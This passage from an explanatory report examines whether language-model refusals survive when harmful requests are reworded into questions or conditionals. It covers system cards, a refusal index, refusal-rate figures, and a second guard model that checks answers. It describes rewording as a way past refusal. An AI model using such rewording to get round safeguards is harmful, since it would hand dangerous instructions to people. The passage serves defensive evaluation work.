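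System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover attacks on refusal but show little evidence of tests for the effect of sentence form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate evaluations for safe completions, challenging prompts, jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. None of the evaluation titles mentions sentence form, though some of the prompts may well be questions or conditionals. Refusal can also weaken from one release to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

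In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an independent index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index is more informative than a refusal rate on plain commands, but showing the effect of grammar would require separate results for each sentence form. No one appears to have published such results for any frontier model of late 2026.

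### The case for relying on refusal

Models still refuse most reworded requests. Gemma-2 2B, a very small model by current standards, refused 86% of the harmful requests that were not commands when each was tried once. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the average refusal rate was 82% for the original wording and 75% for the rewording with the fewest refusals. The six models in the *Door-in-the-Face* study refused 60% to 98% of the requests in standard harmful-request sets, depending on the model and the set. Refusal therefore stops many people who ask once without choosing their wording carefully. It offers much less protection against someone who keeps rewording a request, and for the most dangerous requests even a small failure rate may be too high.

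Adding a second safeguard also helps, even if it misses some harmful requests. Gemma 4 31B on its own answered 53% of Karne's indirect requests, but only 24% were both answered by Gemma and missed by gpt-oss-safeguard. If the two models' errors had been fully independent, that share would have been 22%, only two percentage points lower.

The sentence form of a request may affect a guard's failures less if the guard checks the answer instead of the request. Harmful instructions read much the same whether the user asked for them with a command or a conditional, and a guard that checks only the answer doesn't receive the request. Refusal phrases in the answer can still mislead it, and these might be more common after some forms than others. Developers could test this by running such a guard on harmful answers to all eight forms and comparing how many it misses in each.
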